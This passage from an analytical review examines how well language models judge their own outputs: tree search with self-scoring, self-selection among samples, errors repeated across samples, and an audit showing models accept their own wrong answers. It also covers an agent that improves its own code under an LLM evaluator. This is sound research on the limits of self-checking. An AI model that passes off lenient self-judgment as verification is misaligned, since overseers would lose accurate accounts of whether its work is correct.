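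To control the evaluator's accuracy, they replaced it with a simulated one that had access to the right answer. It computed a true score s between 0 and 1 for each program. With a fixed probability, it returned 1 − s instead of s. An evaluator with 90% accuracy, for example, returned 1 − s one time in ten.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator's accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at 80% accuracy or below, but improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect.

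Their tree search may be so sensitive because of how it scores partial programs. It has the generator finish each partial program several times, scores each finished version, and gives the step the highest score. One reversed score can therefore make a bad step look good. Suppose a step leads to five wrong programs. If the evaluator reverses 20% of its scores, the chance that at least one of the five looks right is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and if it reverses 10%, the chance is 41%.

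Tree search may not be worth using even when the evaluator is 90% accurate. Even with a perfect evaluator, the difference between tree search and re-ranking was statistically significant on Spider (76.2% against 71.0%) but not on Bird or GSM8K.

Real models mostly fell short of 90%. Ziru Chen and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct, used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and counted how often a correct program outscored a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. CodeLlama-13B, judging programs it had written itself, scored 62.2% on GSM8K, 58.2% on Spider and 49.4% on Bird. GPT-4-Turbo scored 93.8% on GSM8K and about 76% on the SQL benchmarks, but it was judging CodeLlama's programs, so its figures don't measure self-evaluation. Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search experiments because of its price.

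These percentages can be compared with the simulated ones if a tie counts as half a success. When 10% of right-or-wrong scores are reversed, a correct program beats a wrong one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time, so its success rate is 90%.

The next table gives the share of problems solved when CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs. The "Greedy" column shows the results of a single greedy decoding attempt, with no evaluator.

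| Benchmark | Greedy | Own scores, re-ranking | Own scores, tree search | Perfect scores, re-ranking | Perfect scores, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 16.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 39.7% | 41.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

The tree-search figures for GSM8K come from 100 of the 500 problems because the method was slow. On both SQL benchmarks, CodeLlama did worse when it chose among its own programs than when it wrote just one. On GSM8K, re-ranking with a perfect evaluator would have gained 24.7 points over greedy generation. Re-ranking with CodeLlama's own scores gained 0.3 points, and re-ranking with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator gained 7.6 points, reaching 47.0%.

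Iterative correction produced the worst result, 10.2% on GSM8K. When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama often copied it and added an explanation in ordinary English. The explanation made the program impossible to run, but it tended to raise the score CodeLlama gave as evaluator because it shared words with the problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored these texts too highly, but this did less damage because it sometimes gave the first program a score high enough to stop the loop.

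The researchers then looked at 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama had misjudged. In half of them, it had given the higher score to a query that would not run. Such failures can be detected automatically, so the researchers gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 79.6% on Bird and from 58.2% to 83.6% on Spider, but only from 62.2% to 70.6% on GSM8K. The smaller gain on GSM8K would make sense if wrong answers to word problems usually come from programs that run but return the wrong number.

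With this feedback, re-ranking on CodeLlama's own scores beat greedy generation on all three benchmarks (65.5%, 21.0% and 42.8%). Tree search still wasn't significantly better than re-ranking with any real evaluator, and in the simulations it took at least 10 to 20 times as long to run. On Bird, with CodeLlama scoring its own programs and no feedback, tree search took 296 seconds per question, compared with 17 for re-ranking and 76 for iterative correction.

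The failures confirm that exploring more would not have been enough. The researchers examined cases where, with the strongest evaluator they had run in full, re-ranking succeeded and a more elaborate method failed. In every setting, at least half of these failures happened because the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. On Spider, iterative correction had 37 such failures, and in 15 of them it found the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one.

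### Larger models as generators and as evaluators

Yao and colleagues' mixed pairs had suggested that the generator was the weak part. Qiqi Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, tested this with open models on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They varied either the generator or the evaluator and simulated the other at a fixed accuracy.

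In the experiments that varied the generator, larger models proposed a higher share of steps from which the puzzle was still solvable. Their advantage grew as the simulated evaluator became more accurate. In the experiments that varied the evaluator, models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters performed almost identically on the Game of 24, however good the simulated generator was, and differed slightly on Knights and Knaves.

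They also ran the complete method with real models as both generator and evaluator. On the Game of 24, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 33.8% of the puzzles when it scored its own steps and 33.4% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored them. When the 8-billion-parameter model generated the steps, it solved 1.3% with its own scores and 1.9% with the larger model's, both below the 2.3% it solved by answering directly.

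Qiqi Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a large generator with a small evaluator, but their results show that the evaluator can be too small. When a 2-billion-parameter model did the scoring, the 70-billion-parameter generator's success rate fell from 33.8% to 10.8%, about what it achieved with a chain of thought and no search (10.4%). Their claim that a larger evaluator brings only a marginal gain therefore holds only for evaluators that are already reasonably competent.

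The two papers' headline conclusions seem opposed largely because the papers varied different things. Ziru Chen's group varied the evaluator's accuracy directly, from poor to perfect, and found that it matters a great deal. Qiqi Chen's group varied the size of the model, which changed accuracy very little on their puzzles. When Qiqi Chen's group simulated evaluators, success also rose with accuracy, and on Knights and Knaves, tree search beat a chain of thought only when the simulated evaluator was highly accurate. Both sets of results fit the view that accurate scores are valuable and that, on some tasks, a bigger model doesn't provide them.

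It is unclear how far this holds on other tasks. On GSM8K, the accuracy in Ziru Chen's experiments was 62.2% for CodeLlama-13B, 72.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 93.8% for GPT-4-Turbo, so a stronger model was a far better evaluator there. The two groups asked for scores differently, one with a single yes-or-no token and the other with the Tree of Thoughts prompts, which could explain part of the disagreement.

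### Why random errors are the wrong test

Both groups simulated evaluator errors as random. In Ziru Chen's simulation, each score had the same chance of being reversed, whatever the program looked like. In Qiqi Chen's, the evaluator picked a promising step with a fixed probability. Neither simulated evaluator consistently accepted particular wrong candidates or tended to fail on the same problems as the generator, so neither simulation can measure how correlated errors affect a search. Their runs with real evaluators and simulated generators took candidate steps from a program, so an 8-billion-parameter model that overlooks its own typical mistakes never had to judge those mistakes.

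It isn't obvious which way this biases the 90% figure. Suppose an evaluator approves 10% of wrong programs, and a bad step leads to five wrong programs. If the errors are independent, the step looks good 41% of the time. If the evaluator approves every wrong program on one problem in ten and none on the others, the step looks good only 10% of the time, so the search follows bad steps less often. But taking a majority of three independent votes would cut the 41% to 13% and leave the 10% unchanged.

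Correlated errors are present in the runs where real models filled both the generator and evaluator roles. These runs don't isolate the errors, but they allow a rough check. If a model were especially bad at judging its own steps, pairing two different models would do better than predicted from how well each model generates and evaluates.

| Task and models | Small model in both roles | Small generator, large evaluator | Large generator, small evaluator | Large model in both roles |
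|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 19% | 31% | 64% | 74% |
| Game of 24, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | 1.3% | 1.9% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Knights and Knaves, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 20.5% | 21.3% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

In the GPT row, the two same-model pairs add up to 93 and the two mixed pairs to 95. For the Llama models, the sums are 35.1 and 35.2 on the Game of 24, and 72.5 and 73.3 on Knights and Knaves. The mixed pairs have the higher sum each time, but the differences are too small to be good evidence of a penalty for self-scoring.

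That is weak evidence that the penalty is zero. With 100 puzzles per cell, the difference between the GPT sums has a standard error of about 9 points if the four runs are independent. Also, the two models in each row come from the same developer, so they probably learned from similar data and may share weaknesses that the check would miss.

### Tree search ablations in 2026

The 2026 papers assume that self-scores are unreliable and try to make some use of them anyway. Sharon says researchers should measure the evaluator's accuracy and calibration separately from the final success rate. He warns that poor calibration leads to "delusional" search, which pursues dead ends with high confidence.

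Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spend Less, Reason Better* that language models overrate their own mediocre steps. In their method, one model searches Wikipedia to answer questions that require several linked facts, and the same model scores each step. The score is a whole number from −4 to +4 for how much the latest step changed the chance of a correct answer, rather than a fresh rating of the state. The program adds this score to the parent's value. Values run from 1 to 10, and the question itself starts at 1. If a step brings no gain, the search moves sideways to a different query. The model answers when a value reaches 8.

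The experiments removed parts of the method one at a time, using the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of ten searches per question. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search that expands states at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search with self-scored steps | 30.9% |
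| The same, growing greedier as the budget runs out | 38.8% |

A tree with no scores did worse than voting, and adding self-scores raised the tree's result by 9.4 points. So a model's scores of its own steps were informative here. Part of the gain may come from the instructions to change direction or dig deeper, which the scores trigger and which were added at the same time. The evaluator also read passages that the search had retrieved, so it had evidence from outside the model, which GPT-4 did not have on the crossword.

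Li and colleagues never ran a version with absolute scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether relative scoring corrects the overrating. Relative scoring also lets errors accumulate along a path. An evaluator that gives every step one point too many would raise a useless path from 1 to 8 in seven steps and then prompt the model to answer. If the evaluator mistakes a false premise for progress, it will report a gain under either scoring system.

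Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a language model as the evaluator in a tree search over versions of a coding agent, where each branch is a change to the agent's own code. Testing a version on benchmark tasks is slow and expensive, so the evaluator compares the code of two versions at a time and picks the one it judges better. The search turns these wins and losses into a ranking and uses it, along with test results, to decide which version to develop next.

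Without the evaluator, the search produced an agent that solved 29.8% of the 225 programming exercises in the Polyglot benchmark. The figure rose to 31.6% when gpt-5-mini evaluated its own changes and to 35.1% when the stronger gpt-5.4 evaluated them. The 1.8-point gain from self-evaluation is smaller than the variation between runs. Four runs of the method with the same coding model ranged from 32.0% to 35.6%.

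The contrast was larger on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks carried out in a computer terminal, where gpt-5 wrote the changes. Without an evaluator, the search ended with an agent that scored 29.2%, no better than the starting one. The best agent scored 34.5% when gpt-5 judged its own changes and 36.7% when gpt-5.4 was the evaluator. Across 20 fully tested versions, the two evaluators ranked about equally well, with rank correlations to the true scores of 0.71 and 0.72. Among its own top five versions, however, gpt-5 ordered only half the pairs correctly, no better than chance, while gpt-5.4 ordered every pair in its top five correctly.

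This is roughly what one would expect if a model can recognise its own bad work but struggles to tell its better attempts apart. gpt-5 could equally be a weaker evaluator of anyone's work. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the evaluator's strength and its relation to the generator, and ran only one search per condition.

How well an evaluator ranks candidates also depends on what it is shown. Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-480B write the changes and judge them, then compared its ranking of 50 versions with their measured accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the prompt contained only the list of edits and 0.68 when it contained the complete files. Some apparent blind spots may therefore be caused by a badly designed prompt.

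In reasoning models, the search happens inside one long trace, so there is no separate evaluator to remove, but the search can still be studied through the trace. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. For the 14 models whose full traces they could read, they used GPT-5 to extract a tree of every move and reply the model considered in each trace.

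In these trees, a model looked at most 1.8 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated four to six for human players of the same game. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

The researchers then tried to predict each chosen move from the extracted tree. One formula scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each player picks the best reply. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the second was right on 1,236 turns and the first on 512. When the researchers deleted selected paragraphs from the traces, the choice of move again depended mainly on the shallow part of the search.

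If this holds beyond one board game, a model can explore the consequences of a step and then choose as though it hadn't, so even a perfectly accurate evaluation deep in the trace would not improve its choice. However, the result depends on the researchers' own formula for scoring positions, and the traces contain no explicit scores from the models. A trace also mentions only some of the opponent's possible replies, so working backwards from an incomplete tree can mislead, and a player might reasonably give that calculation little weight.

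## Tests of whether a model can pick out its own correct answers

A tree search's success rate only indirectly measures how well a model judges its own work, because it also depends on the size of the thoughts, the search rule and the budget. In a simpler test without the search, researchers sample several answers to each question from one model, mark each answer against a reference, and have the same model judge the answers without seeing the marks.

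A model can judge its answers by choosing among them or by grading each one separately. When it chooses, researchers check whether its choices are more accurate than a single sample and how much of the possible gain from drawing several samples they achieve. When it grades, it accepts or rejects each answer or gives it a score. Researchers usually summarize these scores with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect evaluator.

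### Choosing among several samples

Early evidence was discouraging. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, drew several answers per question from models in the Phi-3, LLaMA, Mixtral and GPT families. They compared the accuracy of one answer picked at random (the generation score) with the accuracy of the answer the model chose from the same set (the discrimination score). The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge, answered from memory), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions, graded by GPT-4).

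In 54 of 56 tests, models choosing among their own answers did not do significantly better than picking at random. The two exceptions were both on TriviaQA, where LLaMA-2 70B rose from 53.2% with random picks to 56.4% when it chose, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved. LLaMA-3 70B went from 77.7% to 78.8% on GSM8K, while LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA. The overall pattern was the same when the prompt included worked examples, when the model reasoned before choosing, and when it scored each answer separately.

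These results are weaker than they look from the count of 54. Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that choosing is no better than generating, and failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't confirm it. For example, LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, but this was not statistically significant with 1,319 questions.

The design also can't separate a poor evaluator from samples that rarely differ in correctness. If a model's samples are all right on 60% of questions, all wrong on 25%, and half right on the other 15%, one random sample is right 67.5% of the time and a perfect evaluator would reach only 75%. An evaluator that closed a third of that gap would gain 2.5 points, about what some of the larger models gained.

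In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested models on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them exactly. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then selected one. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right solution on 54.7% of the problems but selected a right one on only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the improvement that sampling made possible, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Majority voting didn't close the gap, because the samples on these problems spread over many different answers.

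These figures imply that a single GPT-5.4-mini sample was right about 35% of the time and that selection raised its accuracy by about 7 points. That gain is larger than Jiang and colleagues would have predicted, but a perfectly reliable checker would have added about 13 points more.

Jain also reports that the gap widens with ability, based on the stronger of the two generators having the larger absolute gap. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A model with more headroom will have a larger absolute gap even if it selects equally well, so the share of headroom recovered is a fairer comparison.

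Jain also had other models do the selecting. A stronger model from a different family raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Jain concludes that an outside evaluator helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. But with 86 problems, those differences are only three problems gained and two lost. The recovery figures are just as sensitive to single problems. GPT-5.4-mini's headroom was about 17 problems, so one more correct choice would have raised its recovery from 36% to about 42%. The gap itself is well supported, since the model passed over a correct solution on 11 of the 47 problems where it had one. The finer comparisons need a larger study, and so far only Jain has reported them.

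*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports more favourable results for self-selection. Its method compares candidates in pairs on separate aspects of quality. With eight candidates per question, a tournament using self-verification selected better than the alternatives in every setting tested. Its advantage was clearest on harder and more varied material, including HMMT (another mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). On AIME, where accuracy was already high, majority voting remained competitive.

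The tournament also beat a method in which the model gave each answer a separate yes-or-no verdict. Comparing two answers may be easier because the evaluator can look at where they diverge. Some evaluators were smaller models from the generator's family, such as GPT-5-mini judging GPT-5.2, so part of the evidence isn't about models evaluating their own answers. The tournament could also beat other selection methods and still miss many of the correct answers among the candidates.

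### Grading answers when the facts are on the page

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions from four reading benchmarks and then judge their own answers. Each question came with a passage containing all the information needed, so missing knowledge could not explain why a model made errors in both tasks. On three of the four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts.

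An evaluator that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the generator. An evaluator whose accuracy is below the generator's therefore gives fewer correct verdicts than one that accepts everything, but its verdicts may still be useful. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Only 76% of its verdicts are correct, but 89% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 80% of all answers. Low evaluation accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a program should ignore the evaluator.

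Bandyopadhyay's other measurements suggest why the models judged poorly. Attention weights set how much each earlier token influences the next computation. The models' attention to the passage was three to five times lower when they judged than when they answered, and they gave little weight to the candidate answer itself. Attention weights are a rough guide to what a model uses, but the pattern fits a model that judges from an impression instead of rereading the text. Further training didn't fix the problem. Training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering.

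How well models judge answers, relative to how well they produce them, varies by task. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested pragmatics, the part of language that depends on context and implication. Open-weight and mid-sized models often failed to produce appropriate utterances but were much better at judging them. Their reliability as judges also changed with the task and the prompt, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

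### Recognising facts the model can't yet recall

Some researchers have found that models check facts better than they recall them, and call the difference the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how this gap arises. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up drug curing a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject a false one.

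Every model family learned to verify the facts before it could recall them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. The researchers found a similar order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using public records that differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor verify the most obscure events, could verify but not recall better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known ones. They never reached that last stage for winning lottery numbers.

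This is good evidence that a model can differ in how well it generates and verifies answers, although both draw on the same training, and that checking an answer can help even on questions of pure memory. The benefit to self-selection is limited, because a model that can't produce a fact rarely has the right answer among its samples. Verification is most useful when the candidates come from elsewhere, or when the model occasionally produces the right answer.

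Most of the wrong candidates in the study were plausible alternatives supplied by the researchers. A model's own wrong answer is harder for it to judge, because the association that produced the answer is still there when the model evaluates it. Davidson and colleagues define a separate measure for candidates the model samples itself, which is the relevant one for a self-check.

Their experiment on changing facts shows how a model can keep accepting an outdated answer after retraining. They trained a model on one answer to a question, then on paraphrases that gave a different answer. The model then generated the new answer, but it accepted both when asked to evaluate them. The new training text never stated that the old answer was now false. If a search included the outdated answer from a document or another model, such a model would probably accept it in a yes-or-no check.

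### Agreement between the two roles is not accuracy

If a model understood a concept one way when writing and another way when judging, its verdicts would be hard to interpret. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often this happens across ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own version. In another, it writes an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for single valid examples but only 0.60 when they had to list several true examples and then endorse them.

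More consistent models are not necessarily safer to leave unsupervised. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models on clinical scenarios with errors that physicians had confirmed. The models whose two roles agreed more were also more likely to repeat those errors, even after the researchers controlled for general medical knowledge. They estimated that a 0.2 higher agreement score went with about 25% higher odds of repeating an error.

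The association rests on differences among ten models. Within a model, agreement with itself on a given concept didn't predict whether it would make errors on that concept. A tendency to say yes could also produce the association, since a model that endorses whatever it sees will look consistent in many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. Either way, agreement between generator and evaluator is a poor substitute for a reference answer, because a model with strongly correlated errors would agree with itself very often.

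### Wrong answers that return in every sample

Sampling again exposes a mistake only if some of the new samples differ from the first answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when sampled again. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires repetition only "across most samples".

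One study counted self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer when resampled, and inconsistent errors, where its answers vary. It used science and trivia questions and tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Scale therefore removed mainly the errors that resampling could have exposed, and a growing share of the remaining errors were self-consistent. The models date from 2024, and the study doesn't establish whether newer training methods have changed the pattern.

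A large majority of samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. One of the two benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed on one answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

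GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. Ding ran a small check with ten samples on each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7's samples had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. These error rates may be too high, because some GPQA questions seem to have faulty answer keys. The key for one question is B, but all four models that Ding compared answered D.

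Some of the agreement also came from bias in which option letters the models chose. The GPT-4.1 models chose D too rarely, regardless of the answer listed there. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. A model can therefore repeat a letter without having a stable answer to the science question.

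Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why the wrong samples agree so often. If a model gives the wrong answer C to a question 80% of the time, a majority of fifty samples will almost always answer C, even if no sample influences another. Zhang and colleagues used other runs on each question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, simulated independent samples from those estimates, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in Ding's data.

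Fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59% to 78% for AIME. Preferences that varied between runs could account for the rest on AIME. In new runs with five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. Drawing more samples therefore mostly gives a more precise measurement of the same preference. The analysis can't show where a preference comes from. The source could be a misconception in the training data, a misleading question or a habit of choosing certain answer letters.

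Different models may have different preferences. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama model could answer. Ding counted only questions that both models failed, and these had just three wrong options. A second model can therefore correct many of the first model's repeated errors, but its agreement on a hard question is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

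### Which errors a self-check catches

Models detect a substantial share of their own mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions without writing out its reasoning. It answered 75.5% correctly. When shown its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

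By Bayes' rule, about 82% of the answers the model confirmed were right, 6 points higher than the accuracy of the unchecked answers. Its rejections were more informative, since roughly 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only about 9% of its answers. Sending the rejected answers to a person or a reference work would be worthwhile, but it would still leave two-thirds of the errors in place.

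The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to verify. Among wrong answers, the classifier predicted which ones Gemma would later accept with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals, including the model's stated confidence. The internal activity also partly caused the verdicts. When the researchers scrambled the answer's representation, error detection disappeared, and restoring the original activity at the line break brought back about three-quarters of it.

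The model's verdict is thus largely set before anyone asks for it. That alone doesn't show that its internal activity separates the right answers it accepts from the wrong ones, because the classifier learned to predict the verdicts, not whether the answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues did find some information about correctness in that activity that the verdicts don't reflect. When Gemma changed a wrong answer after being asked again, the same internal activity predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outward signals did no better than chance.

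How easily a model catches an error depends on what the wrong answer looks like. On 1,929 of the questions, the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o instead of its own. Their figures imply that it accepted about 31% of the plausible ones and under 1% of those from an unrelated field, compared with 68% of its own wrong answers in the main experiment.

The difference between 68% and 31% is harder to interpret. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the GPT-4o answers also covered questions Gemma knew the answer to, where a substitute is easy to spot. The prompt also described the foils as a candidate's answer, not as Gemma's own. Measuring an effect of authorship would require wrong answers from other models to the same questions.

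Tan and colleagues compared several ways of detecting errors, including the model's own verdict. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
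| Disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Disagreement among samples can't detect self-consistent errors, because the samples agree by definition. The model's own verdict doesn't depend on disagreement, yet it still did worse on these errors than on others. The classifiers did better than the verdicts on both kinds of error, which suggests that the models hold information about their mistakes that a yes-or-no question doesn't draw out. However, the classifiers had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong.

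Self-evaluation is thus best at catching slips, which are mistakes that a model makes on some attempts at a question but not on others. A program can often find slips without an evaluator, by drawing a few samples and checking whether they differ. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this disagreement detected slips better than the model's verdict did. Ding found a similar ranking on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini, although the difference was within the margin of error. The verdict is most needed on errors that every sample repeats, but it is only modestly better than guessing on those.

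*TruthfulQA* is the closest test of stable misconceptions, because its questions target false beliefs that many people hold and write down. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared it with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On ARC-Challenge, the small model Qwen-7B separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886 when it verified them, compared with 0.753 for the probability it had given each answer. On TruthfulQA, the probability worked better, with an AUROC of 0.742. Verification scored well below that, and its results changed with the wording of the prompt. It also needed a second request to the model, which the probability did not.

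## Tests of whether a model accepts its own errors more than other models' errors

Kumaran's comparison of Gemma's own wrong answers with GPT-4o's couldn't isolate an effect of authorship, because the two sets of answers didn't cover the same questions. A crossed design makes a fairer comparison. Several models answer the same questions, and every model then judges the same fixed set of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If the researchers keep only the wrong answers, every acceptance is a false acceptance.

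### Separating leniency, plausibility and authorship

Suppose two models, A and B, judge each other's wrong answers and their own, and accept them at these invented rates.

| Evaluator | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |

B may favour its own errors as much as A does, even though it accepts both models' errors at the same rate. An acceptance rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A statistical model can treat the odds as a product of the evaluator's leniency, the plausibility of the generator's errors, and an own-model factor that applies only when the evaluator judges its own answer. This product fits the table exactly if A's errors are twice as plausible as B's, B is half as lenient as A, and the own-model factor is 2 for both.

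The table also fits if the models are equally lenient and their errors equally plausible, but A's odds of accepting an error are four times as high when the error is its own, and B shows no such effect. Two models give too few comparisons to tell these explanations apart. Six models give 30 pairs in which one model judges another, enough to estimate each model's leniency and the plausibility of its errors. The own-model effect is any difference in the six same-model pairs that these estimates don't explain. Researchers report it as an odds ratio, which is 1 if, after these adjustments, an evaluator accepts its own wrong answers as readily as other models'. A ratio of 3 would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 75%.

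### The VeriMap audit

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind, an audit called VeriMap. Six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions from five datasets about medical images such as X-rays and tissue slides. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. A separate text-only model marked the answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of the 100 marks they checked.

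The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and about 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. The errors are correlated in the broad sense that the evaluator errs mostly where the generator did. But a program that accepted everything would show the same pattern even more strongly, so the result could be due to leniency alone.

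Jin and colleagues ran a crossed comparison in which each of six models judged every wrong answer from all six, using the same prompt. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. All six models accepted their own errors more readily than their leniency and the errors' plausibility would predict. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and none was plausibly due to chance.

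A smaller experiment tested whether the effect was specific to errors. The researchers sampled 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and measured how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers, with wrong and correct answers measured separately. The last two columns of the table give these differences in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Own wrong answers accepted | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
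|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

Averaged over the six models, the extra acceptance models gave their own answers was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain the own-error effect. But Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT account for the difference. The other three models, including MedGemma, which has by far the largest odds ratio, favoured their own correct answers about as much as their own wrong ones, or more.

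All six models are small and open-weight, and they did poorly at both answering and evaluating. They answered about 41% of a sample of the questions correctly. Their balanced accuracy as evaluators (the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject) was about 55%, where accepting everything would score 50%. In a side comparison of five models of the same kind, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical benchmarks than on ordinary images. The audit is therefore strong evidence about weak evaluators on a hard visual task, but much weaker evidence about large text models.

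### Which questions the errors come from

The odds ratios may also reflect question difficulty rather than authorship. The evaluator's own errors all come from questions it failed, but another model's errors may come from questions the evaluator can answer, where a wrong answer is easy to spot.

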